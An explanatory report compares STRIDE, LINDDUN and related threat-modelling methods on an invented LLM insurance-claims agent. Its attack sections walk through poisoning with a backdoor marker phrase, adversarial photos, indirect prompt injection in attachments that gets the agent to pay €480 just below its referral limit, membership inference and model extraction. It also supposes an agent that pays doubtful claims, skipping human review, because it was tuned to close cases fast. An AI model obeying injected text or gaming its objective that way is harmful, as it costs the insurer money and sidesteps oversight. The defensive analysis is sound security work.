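# STRIDE, PASTA, LINDDUN, Trike, VAST and OCTAVE as threat-modelling methods for AI systems

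## What is threat modelling, and what does an AI system add to it?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong in a system, done early enough to change the design. The people responsible for the system draw what they are building, look for ways it could fail or be abused, and decide what to change. The usual argument for doing this early is that catching a problem at the design stage saves a much costlier fix later, as Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Threat Modeling*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods.

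Most current threat modelling follows four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack set out in his 2014 book on the subject. The first was originally "What are you building?", as quoted in Packt's *How To Use This Book*. Shostack's *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) words it more loosely as "What are we working on?" The looser wording suits AI systems, since a model that its owner retrains every month is never quite finished. The other three questions are what can go wrong, how the team will deal with it, and whether the team did the job well. According to Tufts University, many organisations have adopted the questions, and they underlie the Threat Modeling Manifesto, which a group of practitioners and researchers wrote in 2020.

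To answer the first question, analysts list the system's assets and draw a diagram of it. Assets are anything worth protecting, such as records, money, a model's weights (the numbers, learnt in training, that determine how it behaves) or a service's uptime. The drawing is usually a data-flow diagram, which shows the system as external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The analyst marks trust boundaries on it, which are the lines where data or control passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. A typical boundary lies between a public website and the company's database. The diagram covers only the first of the four questions, though Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that people sometimes confuse it with the whole threat model.

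The second question is about threats, meaning things that could go wrong and cause harm, whether or not they have happened yet. Security researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat as exploiting a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware, to damage an asset. The wider sense matters for AI because an AI system can do damage even when its code has no flaw and nobody is attacking it. To work out a threat in detail, analysts often draw an attack tree, a technique that Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999. It breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough, while the attacker must complete others together.

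No team can fix everything, so to answer the third question it has to rank threats by risk, which combines how likely a threat is with how much harm it would do. A likely threat that would do little harm may rank below a rare one that would close the business. For the fourth question, the team checks its answers to the first three by reviewing whether the diagram, the threats and the fixes still match the system.

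### Six methods

The four questions tell an analyst what to find out, but not how. Six methods devised before today's AI systems are still the usual starting points, and Shevchenko and colleagues give the origins of all of them:

- STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented in 1999 and Microsoft adopted in 2002, is a checklist of six kinds of security threat to hold against a data-flow diagram.
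- OCTAVE, which the Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division created in 2003 and refined in 2005, assesses the risks to a whole organisation, starting from its critical assets.
- Trike, a security audit framework that Saitta, Larcom and Eddington described in 2005, begins with a table of who may do what to which asset.
- LINDDUN, which goes back to a 2011 paper by Deng, Wuyts and colleagues, is a checklist of privacy threats built on much the same plan as STRIDE.
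- PASTA, which Tony UcedaVélez developed in 2012, runs through seven stages from a company's business objectives to a ranked set of attacks.
- VAST, which Anurag Agarwal created around a commercial tool called ThreatModeler, aims at large organisations with many development teams; the survey gives no year for it, but cites a description from April 2016.

OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a collection of techniques from a software-security community, sorts techniques by which of the four questions they help to answer. This is also a useful way to sort these six methods, because they serve different purposes. STRIDE and LINDDUN are mainly ways of finding threats. Much of the work in PASTA and OCTAVE is deciding which threats matter to the business.

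### The claims assistant

This report compares the methods by trying them on the same invented system. An insurance company handles small household claims with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text that can read and write. This one can also interpret photos. The model works as a claims agent. It reads the claim, looks up the customer, and then either orders a payment or passes the case to a human claims officer. It may order payments of up to €500 without human approval.

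The diagram has two external entities, the claimant and the claims officer, and four processes: mail intake, the claims agent, a payment service and a monthly fine-tuning job. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on examples of the task it performs. The three data stores hold customer records, closed claims for training, and the model weights. Ten data flows connect the entities, processes and stores.

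| Flow | From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant | Mail intake | Claim form, letters, damage photos, attachments |
| 2 | Mail intake | Claims agent | The same material, opened and sorted |
| 3 | Customer records | Claims agent | Policy details and past claims |
| 4 | Claims agent | Payment service | An order to pay, up to €500 |
| 5 | Payment service | Claimant | Money |
| 6 | Claims agent | Claims officer | Larger or doubtful claims |
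| 7 | Claims agent | Closed claims | The finished claim and the decision on it |
| 8 | Closed claims | Fine-tuning job | The month's training examples |
| 9 | Fine-tuning job | Model weights | Updated weights |
| 10 | Model weights | Claims agent | The model that decides the next month's claims |

What the officer does with a case after flow 6 lies outside the drawing.

The obvious trust boundary runs between the claimant and the company, and flows 1 and 5 cross it. Inspecting what comes in at that boundary and trusting the rest of the system would mostly be enough on an ordinary diagram, but it is not enough here because the claimant's words pass from mail intake to the agent, then into the closed claims, and affect the model's weights through the fine-tuning job. Flows 7 to 10 also form a loop, so the system learns next month from this month's decisions. A dishonest letter can therefore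 change how the company treats other people's claims, whereas in a conventional claims database it would corrupt only one file.

### Attacks on the model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning; older security taxonomies cover break-ins to servers and networks. Foundjem and colleagues similarly distinguish traditional threats, which come in mainly through network endpoints, operating-system flaws and user credentials, from threats specific to machine learning, which come in through training data, learned parameters and the inputs a model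 receives in use. An AI system is exposed to both kinds of threat.

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A crude attack worsens the model's performance across the board, which the owner can usually detect from standard accuracy measurements. A backdoor is harder to detect. In the first example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learnt to assign any image with the patch to that class. An attacker who can't control the labels can still plant a backdoor, though this "clean-label" version typically takes more poisoned examples.

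That is roughly the position of a dishonest claimant. He writes the claim, and the agent labels it by approving it or not. A backdoor attack also requires control over the later claim that will carry the trigger, and he has that too. Vassilev and colleagues report that without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a phrase that appears in many approved claims may be a trigger, or it may be how people in one town describe a burst pipe.

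An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. Here the attacker leaves the training alone and works on the finished model. Take a classifier f, an image x, and a label t that the attacker would like the image to get. One early formulation looks for the smallest change δ that achieves this:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

An attacker with full access to the model can build an adversarial image using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would shift the output. An attacker without that access can query the model repeatedly and adjust the image each time, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, build the adversarial example on that, and try it on the real target, where it may well work too. The substitute looks more practical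 against the claims assistant, because a claimant gets only one answer per claim and could hardly file 1,000 claims for the same broken window. The attacker may not even need a substitute, since the people who evaded one commercial phishing detector did so by cropping, masking and blurring.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. This works because an LLM receives its operator's instructions and the material to work on through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They separate direct injection, by the person using the system, from indirect injection, by a third party who controls a document or web page that the model will read. Instructions in an attachment to an insurance claim are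 closer to the indirect kind, because the claimant never types at the agent's prompt and the company that runs the agent bears the loss. The attacker can also hide the instructions where a human reading the file would not see them.

Defences against injection include filtering instructions out of incoming documents and training models to prioritise some sources of instruction over others. None offers full protection. Designers can instead assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and limit its effects, for example by dividing work among several models with different permissions.

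Membership inference and model extraction have a different purpose, which is to get information out of the model. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the examples it trains on. The simplest attack therefore measures the loss on a record x with known outcome y, and guesses that the record was in the training data if

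loss(f(x), y) < τ

where the threshold τ is the average loss over the training examples. More elaborate attacks use shadow models. These are imitations of the target, trained on data that the attacker knows, and they show how a model's output differs between records it has trained on and records it has not. A correct guess can be harmful on its own. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership gives away the diagnosis; in the claims assistant it would give away that somebody had made a claim. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an attacker learns, puts a ceiling on the attack's success, but a strict setting costs accuracy.

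Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or weights by querying it. Jagielski and colleagues showed that exact extraction is impossible, so attackers generally settle for a substitute that performs about as well on the same task. But Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden dimensions and one layer of commercial LLMs from queries alone. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good copy can prepare adversarial examples on it in private. Extraction and membership inference both look fairly hard for an outsider to carry out against the claims assistant, since an outsider learns little more than whether a claim was paid. However, some versions of membership inference need only the model's decisions, and an employee would see a good deal more than an outsider.

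All this makes the third and fourth questions harder to answer for an AI system than for ordinary software. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and designers adopt many of the defences because they appear to work. Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of 13 published defences against adversarial examples and got past all of them. A team that has listed a threat and installed a published defence against it has therefore still not shown that it did a good job.

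### From answers to actions

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, as well as answering in text. A surrounding program runs the model in a loop: it sends a prompt, reads the output, runs any tool the output specifies, and puts the result into the next prompt. The claims assistant would have tools for looking up customer records, ordering payments and making referrals to the officer.

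The loop changes the consequences of fooling the model but adds no new way to fool it. When a model that only answers misjudges a claim, a person can still reject its recommendation, but when the claims agent misjudges one, the payment service sends the money. Conventional access control helps little because the order comes from the right process, with valid credentials, for an amount within its limit. The €500 limit caps each payment but not the total, so a thousand wrongful payments of €480 would come to €480,000 without an officer looking at any of them. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still in its early stages.

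### Four test cases

Every method faces the same four failures of the claims assistant.

1. **Poisoning.** A fraudster sends in a number of genuine-looking claims that all contain the same marker phrase. The agent approves them, they enter the training set, and the monthly fine-tuning job teaches the model to favour the phrase. The fraudster can then put it in a claim that deserves to fail.
2. **Altered photo.** A claimant changes a damage photo so that the model misreads it, for instance as serious damage where there is only a scratch.
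3. **Injected instruction.** Text in an attachment makes the agent approve €480. The amount is just under the limit, so the case never reaches the officer.
4. **No attacker.** The company has tuned the agent to close cases fast. A referral keeps a case open and a payment closes it, so the agent pays doubtful claims that it should have passed on. Nobody has lied to it or tampered with anything, and each payment is within its authority.

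The first three cases fit on one attack tree, whose root is the attacker's goal of being paid €480 for damage that does not justify it. Altering the photo and injecting an instruction are separate branches, and either would be enough. Poisoning is a third branch, but the attacker must complete all of its steps: get enough marked claims approved, wait for the fine-tuning job to run, then file a claim that exploits the poisoned model. The fourth case doesn't fit on the tree because it has no attacker, and so no goal to put at the root. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can make AI systems fail without an adversary, for example through plain inaccuracy, but they leave such failures out of the NIST taxonomy. A company that relied on that taxonomy alone could cover the first three cases and still lose money every week to the fourth.

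### Three verdicts

Each method gets one of three verdicts for each test case. A threat is *prompted* if a competent analyst who had never heard of the attack would probably find it by working through the method's questions. It is *recordable* if the method has a place for it, but only an analyst who already knows of it would write it down. It is *outside* if the method has no place for it.

If a checklist includes the question "who can influence the data that the model learns from?", an analyst who works through the diagram with it will come to the claimant and consider poisoning. If the checklist has only a general heading for corrupted data, the analyst can record poisoning there but has to think of it first. If the form requires a named attacker for every entry, the analyst can't record the agent that pays too readily, because no attacker is involved.

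The comparison depends mainly on the difference between threats a method prompts a team to consider and threats it only lets the team record. Security categories tend to be broad, so an expert who reads them generously can fit nearly any attack on a model into one of them. This reflects the expert's knowledge and is only weak evidence that the method would help a team that has never built an AI system.

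The verdicts are the author's own reading of each method, applied to an invented system. They are not published findings, and no experiment supports them. Some are close, and another analyst could reasonably disagree, particularly where a method leaves many decisions to the person running the session.

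## What does STRIDE find in an AI system, and what does it miss?

The six letters of STRIDE each stand for a kind of threat that violates one property of a secure system. Kohnfelder and Garg devised the checklist in 1999. An analyst using it goes through the parts of a system and asks how someone could break each property. The definitions here follow Shevchenko and colleagues, and the examples come from the claims assistant.

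| Threat | Property violated | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone pretends to be another person or program | A fraudster files a claim on a stranger's policy |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone modifies something on disk, on a network, in memory or elsewhere | A clerk edits a closed claim |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone denies having done something | A claimant denies having received the money |
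| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone sees information they have no right to see | An engineer reads a neighbour's burglary claim |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone exhausts what the service needs to run | A flood of junk claims stops mail intake |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Someone does what they have no authority to do | A hijacked mail-intake process orders a payment |

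Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, describe the procedure in four steps. The analyst first draws the data-flow diagram and writes down the security assumptions, such as whether an attacker could listen in on the network. The analyst then uses a table to match each type of element with the kinds of threat it is open to. Third, the analyst examines each match using threat trees, ready-made branching lists of specific threats, of which Microsoft's reference book on the method has 12. The analyst can skip threats that the assumptions rule out, such as an attack on a channel's encryption when the channel has none. Finally, the analyst writes up the remaining threats.

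Ranking the threats requires a separate scheme, such as Microsoft's DREAD. The analyst scores each threat for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores.

The method has two variants. In STRIDE-per-element, the analyst examines each element of the diagram by itself. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst goes through the diagram one exchange at a time, such as the claims agent sending an order to the payment service, and looks for what could go wrong between the two ends. The per-interaction table is larger. Shostack's 2014 book describes it as "too complex to use without a reference chart handy", as Mbaka and Tuma (2022) note in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. STRIDE-per-interaction therefore has a reputation as the variant for experts.

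### Sixty-seven questions

Applied per element, STRIDE gives 67 questions about the claims assistant.

| Element type | Number in the diagram | Threats that apply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 2 | Spoofing, repudiation | 4 |
| Process | 4 | All six | 24 |
| Data store | 3 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 9 |
| Data flow | 10 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 30 |
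| Total | 19 | | 67 |

Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service get 17 questions each, spoofing and repudiation six each, and elevation of privilege only four. The counts differ because the diagram has more arrows than boxes, not because of where the danger lies. Four questions about the misuse of authority seem too few for a system whose main novelty is a process that can spend the company's money.

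Scandariato and colleagues found the same tilt towards tampering, information disclosure and denial of service in a study of student teams. The teams' diagrams averaged about 14 elements, somewhat fewer than the claims assistant's, but the full list of threats that could apply to each diagram averaged 214. The list is so long because every question leads to a threat tree, with as many as 16 end points for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

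Most of the 67 questions have dull answers. Three that are worth the time are these:

- *Could something other than the claims agent send the payment service an order?* (Spoofing, claims agent.) If the payment service pays any order under €500 that looks as if it came from the agent, an intruder on the company's network has no need to fool the model at all. The agent should authenticate every order.
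- *Could anyone but the fine-tuning job change the model weights?* (Tampering, model weights.) Somebody with write access to that file could change the outcome of every claim next month, and a colleague who opened the file would see only numbers. The company should restrict access and have the job sign each new version.
- *Could anyone dispute how the company came to pay a claim?* (Repudiation, claims agent.) The weights change every month, so a log that records only "paid" leaves no way to reconstruct an old decision. The log needs the version of the model, the material it read and the tools it used.

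The first two questions would also come up for a conventional payment system. That is a point in STRIDE's favour, because most of an AI system is ordinary software and attackers will exploit ordinary weaknesses. The third question is also an old one, but its answer changes when a model makes the decision.

Few teams answer every question separately. Microsoft's documentation allows analysts to treat several elements of the same type as one, a shortcut called reduction, and every team in the student study used it. This is a risk for the claims assistant. Flows 1 and 8 are both data flows that carry claims, so an analyst could reasonably examine one and copy the answers to the other. But the data on flow 8 will alter the model, and the diagram doesn't show that difference. Shevchenko and colleagues make a related complaint, that a data-flow diagram cannot represent the security decisions in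 a design.

### Poisoning as tampering

An analyst who puts data poisoning under tampering, the obvious STRIDE category, will look for the wrong thing. Scandariato and colleagues define tampering as an attacker "illegitimately modifying application resources", so the analyst will naturally look for a change that somebody had no permission to make, but data poisoning involves no such change.

An analyst can ask STRIDE's tampering question at each step of the fraudster's attack, answer it correctly, install good controls, and still have a poisoned model at the end of the month, because nobody in the attack changes data without permission. The fraudster's marker phrase enters on flow 1, in a letter that he wrote himself. Someone could alter the letter on its way, but nobody does. Mail intake passes it unchanged to the claims agent, which approves the claim and files it with the closed claims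 over flow 7, as it is supposed to. Nobody without permission changes the records in the closed-claims store. The fine-tuning job then reads them over flow 8 and writes new weights over flow 9, and it is the only process that is supposed to do so.

The usual remedies for tampering don't help either, because the marked claims would pass every check. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021), a set of slides by a Software Engineering Institute researcher, lists the standard mitigations in Microsoft applications as mandatory integrity controls, access control lists and digital signatures. The first two keep out people who have no right to write to the data, and a signature shows that a record has not changed since its author signed it.

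In STRIDE, integrity means roughly that data stays as the authorised parties left it. Poisoned training data can have integrity in this sense even though its examples are not a fair sample of honest claims and good decisions, and none of the six categories covers that flaw.

The attack could arguably count as tampering under STRIDE, since Shevchenko and colleagues' definition doesn't mention permission and the fraudster does indirectly modify the weights on the company's disk. Some analysts would surely trace the weights back through the fine-tuning job, the closed claims and the agent to the claimant, but STRIDE wouldn't prompt them to. STRIDE-per-element examines each element separately, and STRIDE-per-interaction covers only the two ends of one exchange, while the poisoning passes along six flows and takes at least a month. *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of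 Software Systems* (Tuma, 2018) contrasts both variants with end-to-end techniques, in which the analyst looks for threats to a whole chain of components. Such a technique would have a better chance of finding the poisoning.

Elevation of privilege could also be the heading, since the fraudster gains influence over how the company decides claims. An expert could justify either heading, but a novice probably wouldn't think of them. Poisoning is therefore *recordable* under STRIDE. It would be *prompted* if STRIDE included a direct question about who can influence the training data, as some versions made for AI do.

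### The photo, the attachment and the agent that pays too readily

For the altered photo, the closest question is again about tampering with flow 1. An analyst who had never heard of adversarial examples would very likely write "claimant sends a doctored photo", because that is an old kind of insurance fraud. That covers about half of the threat, and the other half needs a different defence. A doctored photo shows damage that never happened, so the company would look for signs of editing or ask for a second picture. An adversarial photo may show the real scratch clearly to any person, yet make the model misjudge it. To catch that, the company has to test the model or have people check a sample of the small claims it pays. None of the six categories suggests that a process might misjudge its input. The verdict is *recordable*, though it is close.

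STRIDE does better with the injected instruction. For the claims agent, the elevation-of-privilege question is whether someone could get the agent to do something they have no authority to do themselves. The claimant can't approve claims, but the agent can, and it reads everything the claimant sends. Any competent analyst knows about SQL injection, and Mead lists input validation among the standard mitigations for elevation of privilege. The analyst is therefore already thinking about hostile input and can easily go on to ask whether a letter could contain instructions, so the threat counts as *prompted*.

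The analyst may find this threat but close it too soon. Input validation works well where a program can tell a command from data by its form, which a language model can't reliably do. If a team writes "input validation" next to this threat and moves on, the agent will still pay the €480.

STRIDE misses the case with no attacker. When the agent pays doubtful claims because the company tuned it to close cases fast, nobody has impersonated anyone or altered a record. No information has leaked, the service is running, and each payment is within the agent's authority. All six properties hold while the company loses money. Repudiation is the only category that allows for an honest party, since Shevchenko and colleagues note that a person who denies an action may be telling the truth. It doesn't help here because nobody disputes who paid.

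### A published use: detecting pedestrians

These verdicts come from an invented system, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied STRIDE to a real design. Their paper, *SecMLOps*, proposes a framework for building security into the whole life of a machine-learning system and illustrates it with software that detects pedestrians in camera images, for uses such as self-driving cars. Their diagram has two external entities (the source of the images and the supplier of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores.

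The standard per-element table would give 58 questions for a diagram of this size. Zhang and colleagues instead filled in all six columns for all 16 elements, making 96 cells. Each cell has a rating for how likely the threat is and a colour for how much harm it would do. They rated six cells as highly likely. Five concern the image source or the first data flow, which carries the incoming images, and the sixth is denial of service against the last of the four processes.

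They placed the main attacks on the model as follows:

- Poisoned images and adversarial examples appear mainly under spoofing of the image source, with altered images under tampering as well.
- Pretrained models with hidden backdoors appear under spoofing of the model supplier.
- Model theft and membership inference appear under information disclosure, as things an attacker could do with leaked details of the system.

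Every major attack on the model fit somewhere in STRIDE, but some of the placements are odd. Feeding a camera system poisoned images, for example, isn't spoofing on a strict definition, because the attacker need not pretend to be anyone else. Two of the six highest ratings, for tampering with the image source and for spoofing of the first data flow, are in cells that the standard table leaves empty, so an analyst who followed the table exactly would have missed them. Zhang and colleagues write that poisoning differs fundamentally from traditional threats to data integrity, because corrupting as little as 5–10% of the data can significantly degrade the model.

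STRIDE gave the team a place to record these entries, but the knowledge of weaknesses specific to machine learning came from one member, a data scientist. A security engineer ran the sessions, and the system's architect mapped the data flows. One of the chosen defences, training the model on adversarial examples, came out of a discussion in which the data scientist demonstrated an attack. Without the data scientist, the team might have filled the matrix with conventional threats.

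The list of controls supports the same conclusion. To protect integrity, Zhang and colleagues propose checksums and digital signatures, which would miss poisoned data that arrives through the proper channel. They also propose screening incoming data for anomalies and comparing it with a reserve of verified clean examples (at least 10% of the training data). These controls might catch the poisoned data. For the claims assistant, the reserve could consist of claims that a person had checked.

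Failures with no attacker don't appear in the matrix. The framework covers them separately, through vehicle safety standards and monitoring for drift, which is gradual change in the data or the model's behaviour.

The case study illustrates the framework but does not test STRIDE. Zhang and colleagues then ran experiments, but these measured how well defences withstood poisoning and adversarial examples. There was no second team working without STRIDE for comparison.

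### What experiments have measured

For conventional systems there is better evidence. Researchers usually score a threat-modelling exercise on two measures. Precision is the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall is the share of valid threats that the team reported:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of valid threats reported, FP the number of invalid ones reported, and FN the number of valid threats that the team overlooked.

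Scandariato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical study of STRIDE, with 57 master's students in computer science over three years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a publishing system for online newspapers that had no security controls yet. The students had three lectures and a four-hour supervised session, which is more training than most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly get, and then about ten days to finish. Two of the researchers marked the reports independently and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats.

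The teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of analysis, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. Their precision was good, at 0.81, but their recall was 0.36, so they missed nearly two thirds of the threats on the researchers' list.

Most teams did worse than that average. The best team found 53 valid threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Without the best team, average recall would have been about 0.29. There was no link between the time a team spent and the number of valid threats it found. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seem to have had little idea of how much they had missed. They missed the most threats under denial of service, almost three times as many as they found. About half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong.

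In the third year, 16 students in four teams first added authentication and authorisation to the same system. Their diagrams were more than three times as large. They found 0.5 valid threats per hour, well under a third of the earlier rate, and precision and recall were also slightly lower. The sample was small, the drop in speed was not statistically significant, and only one researcher marked the reports.

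The study also contains a finding in STRIDE's favour. Before using the method, the third-year teams assumed that some form of authentication was in place, although their instructions told them to specify it. Afterwards they wrote requirements for strong credentials, secure channels, session time-outs and monitoring log-in attempts. The evidence from four teams is suggestive at best, but it fits the hope that a checklist will make people examine things they had taken for granted.

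Tuma and Scandariato then compared the two variants in 2018, with 110 students and a home monitoring system. According to Tuma, the idea was that analysts might do better if they considered more of the system at once. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the experiment in 2022 with 45 students, most of them working in pairs.

| Study | Variant | Valid threats per hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
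| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1–2 | Per element | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | Per element | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | 4.35 | 0.62 | About 0.5 for the study |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | 3.27 | 0.58 | About 0.5 for the study |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 2.5 | 0.40 | Not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 3.57 | 0.43 | Not measured |

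The rows are hard to compare. Scandariato and colleagues counted the hours of every team member, whereas Mbaka and Tuma measured the elapsed time for each pair. The 2022 marking was also strict, and any threat without a proper description counted as invalid. One pair that listed categories without explaining them had seven valid threats and 63 invalid ones.

Within each experiment, the comparison of variants is fair but inconclusive. STRIDE-per-element did slightly better in 2018 and STRIDE-per-interaction in 2022. The differences in speed and precision were not statistically significant in either year, though recall did differ significantly in 2018. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, to within half a threat per hour and five percentage points of precision, but couldn't show that they were. A team can choose between the two by personal preference. The students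 who used STRIDE-per-interaction quite liked it, while most of those who used STRIDE-per-element did not like that variant.

The Software Engineering Institute ran a larger trial in 2015 and 2016, comparing STRIDE with Security Cards and Persona non Grata. Security Cards is a deck of 42 cards that prompts a group to brainstorm about attackers and the harm they could do. In Persona non Grata, the team invents specific attackers, with motives and skills, and works out what each would try. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports that more than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learnt one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance application or a drone, then learnt another method and applied it to the other system.

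The 13 STRIDE teams' results varied greatly, so one team finding a threat gave little assurance that another would. Together, the 23 Security Cards teams found the most types of threat, but their results also varied a good deal. The 17 Persona non Grata teams found a narrower range more consistently. Teams did not report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods. The trial used a "lightweight" version of STRIDE from Ford, so it is weaker evidence about the full procedure. Still, Mead's later slides describe STRIDE in general as time-consuming and prone to giving different results depending on who uses it.

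### From newspapers and drones to AI systems

None of these experiments was designed to test STRIDE on a machine-learning model, but they are relevant to the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software, such as the claims assistant's mail intake, payment service and customer database. There is no reason to think a team would examine these more thoroughly because a language model sits between them, and it would probably be less thorough if the model took up most of its attention. A company that runs STRIDE once, with one team, should expect to miss many conventional threats.

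The trials provide almost no evidence about attacks on the model itself, partly because of how the researchers scored them. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as valid only if it matched an end point in one of Microsoft's threat trees. A recall of 0.36 therefore means that students found 36% of the applicable threats in STRIDE's own catalogue. The study didn't address how much of the full range of possible threats that catalogue covers. If the newspaper system had contained a model, and a team had written down a poisoning attack that matched no end point, the markers would have had to count it as a mistake.

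A proper test would give several teams the same AI system, have only some of them use STRIDE, and score what each team finds against a list of threats that doesn't come from STRIDE. In 2021 Mead still listed a similar study as an idea for future research, which would try several methods on systems that use machine learning to see which are effective.

### "The most mature method"

Shevchenko and colleagues call STRIDE the most mature threat-modelling method. They give no criteria, but several facts could explain their judgement. The method is old and easy to learn, it has gained new tables and the two variants over the years, and a free Microsoft tool supports it. According to Scandariato and colleagues, Microsoft uses it routinely on all its products, and certification courses teach it. Researchers have also tested it more than once, whereas Mead describes the lack of empirical evaluation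 as a weakness of threat-modelling methods generally.

All of this is good evidence that a team can learn STRIDE quickly and find help with it, but the best measurements available suggest that the team won't find most of the threats. STRIDE's maturity also doesn't mean that anyone is keeping it up to date. Its categories date from 1999, 18 years before the first backdoor attack on a classifier. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, Microsoft no longer maintained STRIDE by 2018, although its tool was still available. Scandariato and colleagues report that Microsoft had never published a figure for how effective the method is.

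## How does LINDDUN handle personal data inside a model?

The claims assistant can harm a customer's privacy without any breach of security. Suppose a customer's list of stolen goods includes an insulin pump, and the claims agent infers that she has diabetes and adds this to the closed claim. STRIDE's information disclosure category covers people who see information they have no right to see. The agent had permission to read the list and write the record, so an analyst using that category would have nothing to report. LINDDUN is meant for problems like this one. It covers threats to the data subject, the person the data describe, and those threats can come from the company that holds the data.

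The definitions here follow *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026). The older names come from *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* (Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, 2018).

| Current name | Older name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Linkability | Someone connects data items or actions to learn more about a person or group | The agent compares two claims and concludes that a couple has separated |
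| Identifying | Identifiability | Someone learns who a person is, through a leak, deduction or inference | An engineer recognises a neighbour in a claim without a name on it |
| Non-repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone can attribute a claim to a person, who cannot deny it | A log preserves a letter that a customer has withdrawn |
| Detecting | Detectability | Someone deduces a person's involvement by observation | An error message reveals that a person holds a policy |
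| Data disclosure | Disclosure of information | Someone collects, stores, processes or shares too much personal data | The training examples include customers' names |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Unawareness | People know too little about the use of their data, or have too little say in it | A customer has no idea that her claim will train a model |
| Non-compliance | Non-compliance | The organisation departs from the law, standards or good practice | The company keeps claims for longer than the law allows |

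LINDDUN's 2018 definitions of linkability, identifiability, detectability and disclosure all began with an adversary. The current definitions don't mention one, and data disclosure now includes a company collecting too much data, even if nobody steals it. The name also now includes "unintervenability", which means that people can't see, correct or erase the data about them.

### From the diagram to a solution

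Wuyts (2015), in *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures*, a doctoral thesis on the method, sets out six steps. Here they are with one threat to the claims assistant followed all the way through:

1. Draw the data-flow diagram. Flow 8 carries closed claims to the fine-tuning job.
2. Use a mapping table to see which categories apply to each element. Data disclosure applies to data flows.
3. Work through the threat trees for those categories, and write down the threats and any assumptions. The training examples contain names and addresses, which the job doesn't need.
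4. Rank the threats. This one recurs every month and affects every claimant.
5. Turn the threats into privacy requirements. The fine-tuning job must receive no names or addresses.
6. Choose solutions that meet the requirements. A filter removes the identifying details before flow 8.

A LINDDUN threat tree starts from one of the seven categories and branches into increasingly specific causes. The 2018 mapping table yields 108 questions for the claims assistant, compared with 67 under STRIDE.

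| Element type | Number in the diagram | Categories that apply | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | 2 | Linking, identifying, unawareness | 6 |
| Process | 4 | All except unawareness | 24 |
| Data store | 3 | All except unawareness | 18 |
| Data flow | 10 | All except unawareness | 60 |
| Total | 19 | | 108 |

An analyst can quickly dismiss many of LINDDUN's threat categories. At one step in a genomic data workflow, NIST's analysts kept only linking, because sending a sample to a technician known for work on a particular disease could link the sample to that disease. They dismissed detecting, for instance, because the workflow needed the sample to be identifiable.

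Sion and colleagues argue that going through the elements one at a time makes analysts miss some threats, pursue others that can't occur, and record the same threat several times. In the claims assistant, an analyst who looks only at the customer records will notice that they identify people, but may overlook the agent's request for a record, which reveals that the customer has just made a claim. Sion and colleagues therefore proposed a per-interaction version, like STRIDE's, in which the analyst considers the source, flow and destination together. The claims assistant has ten such interactions.

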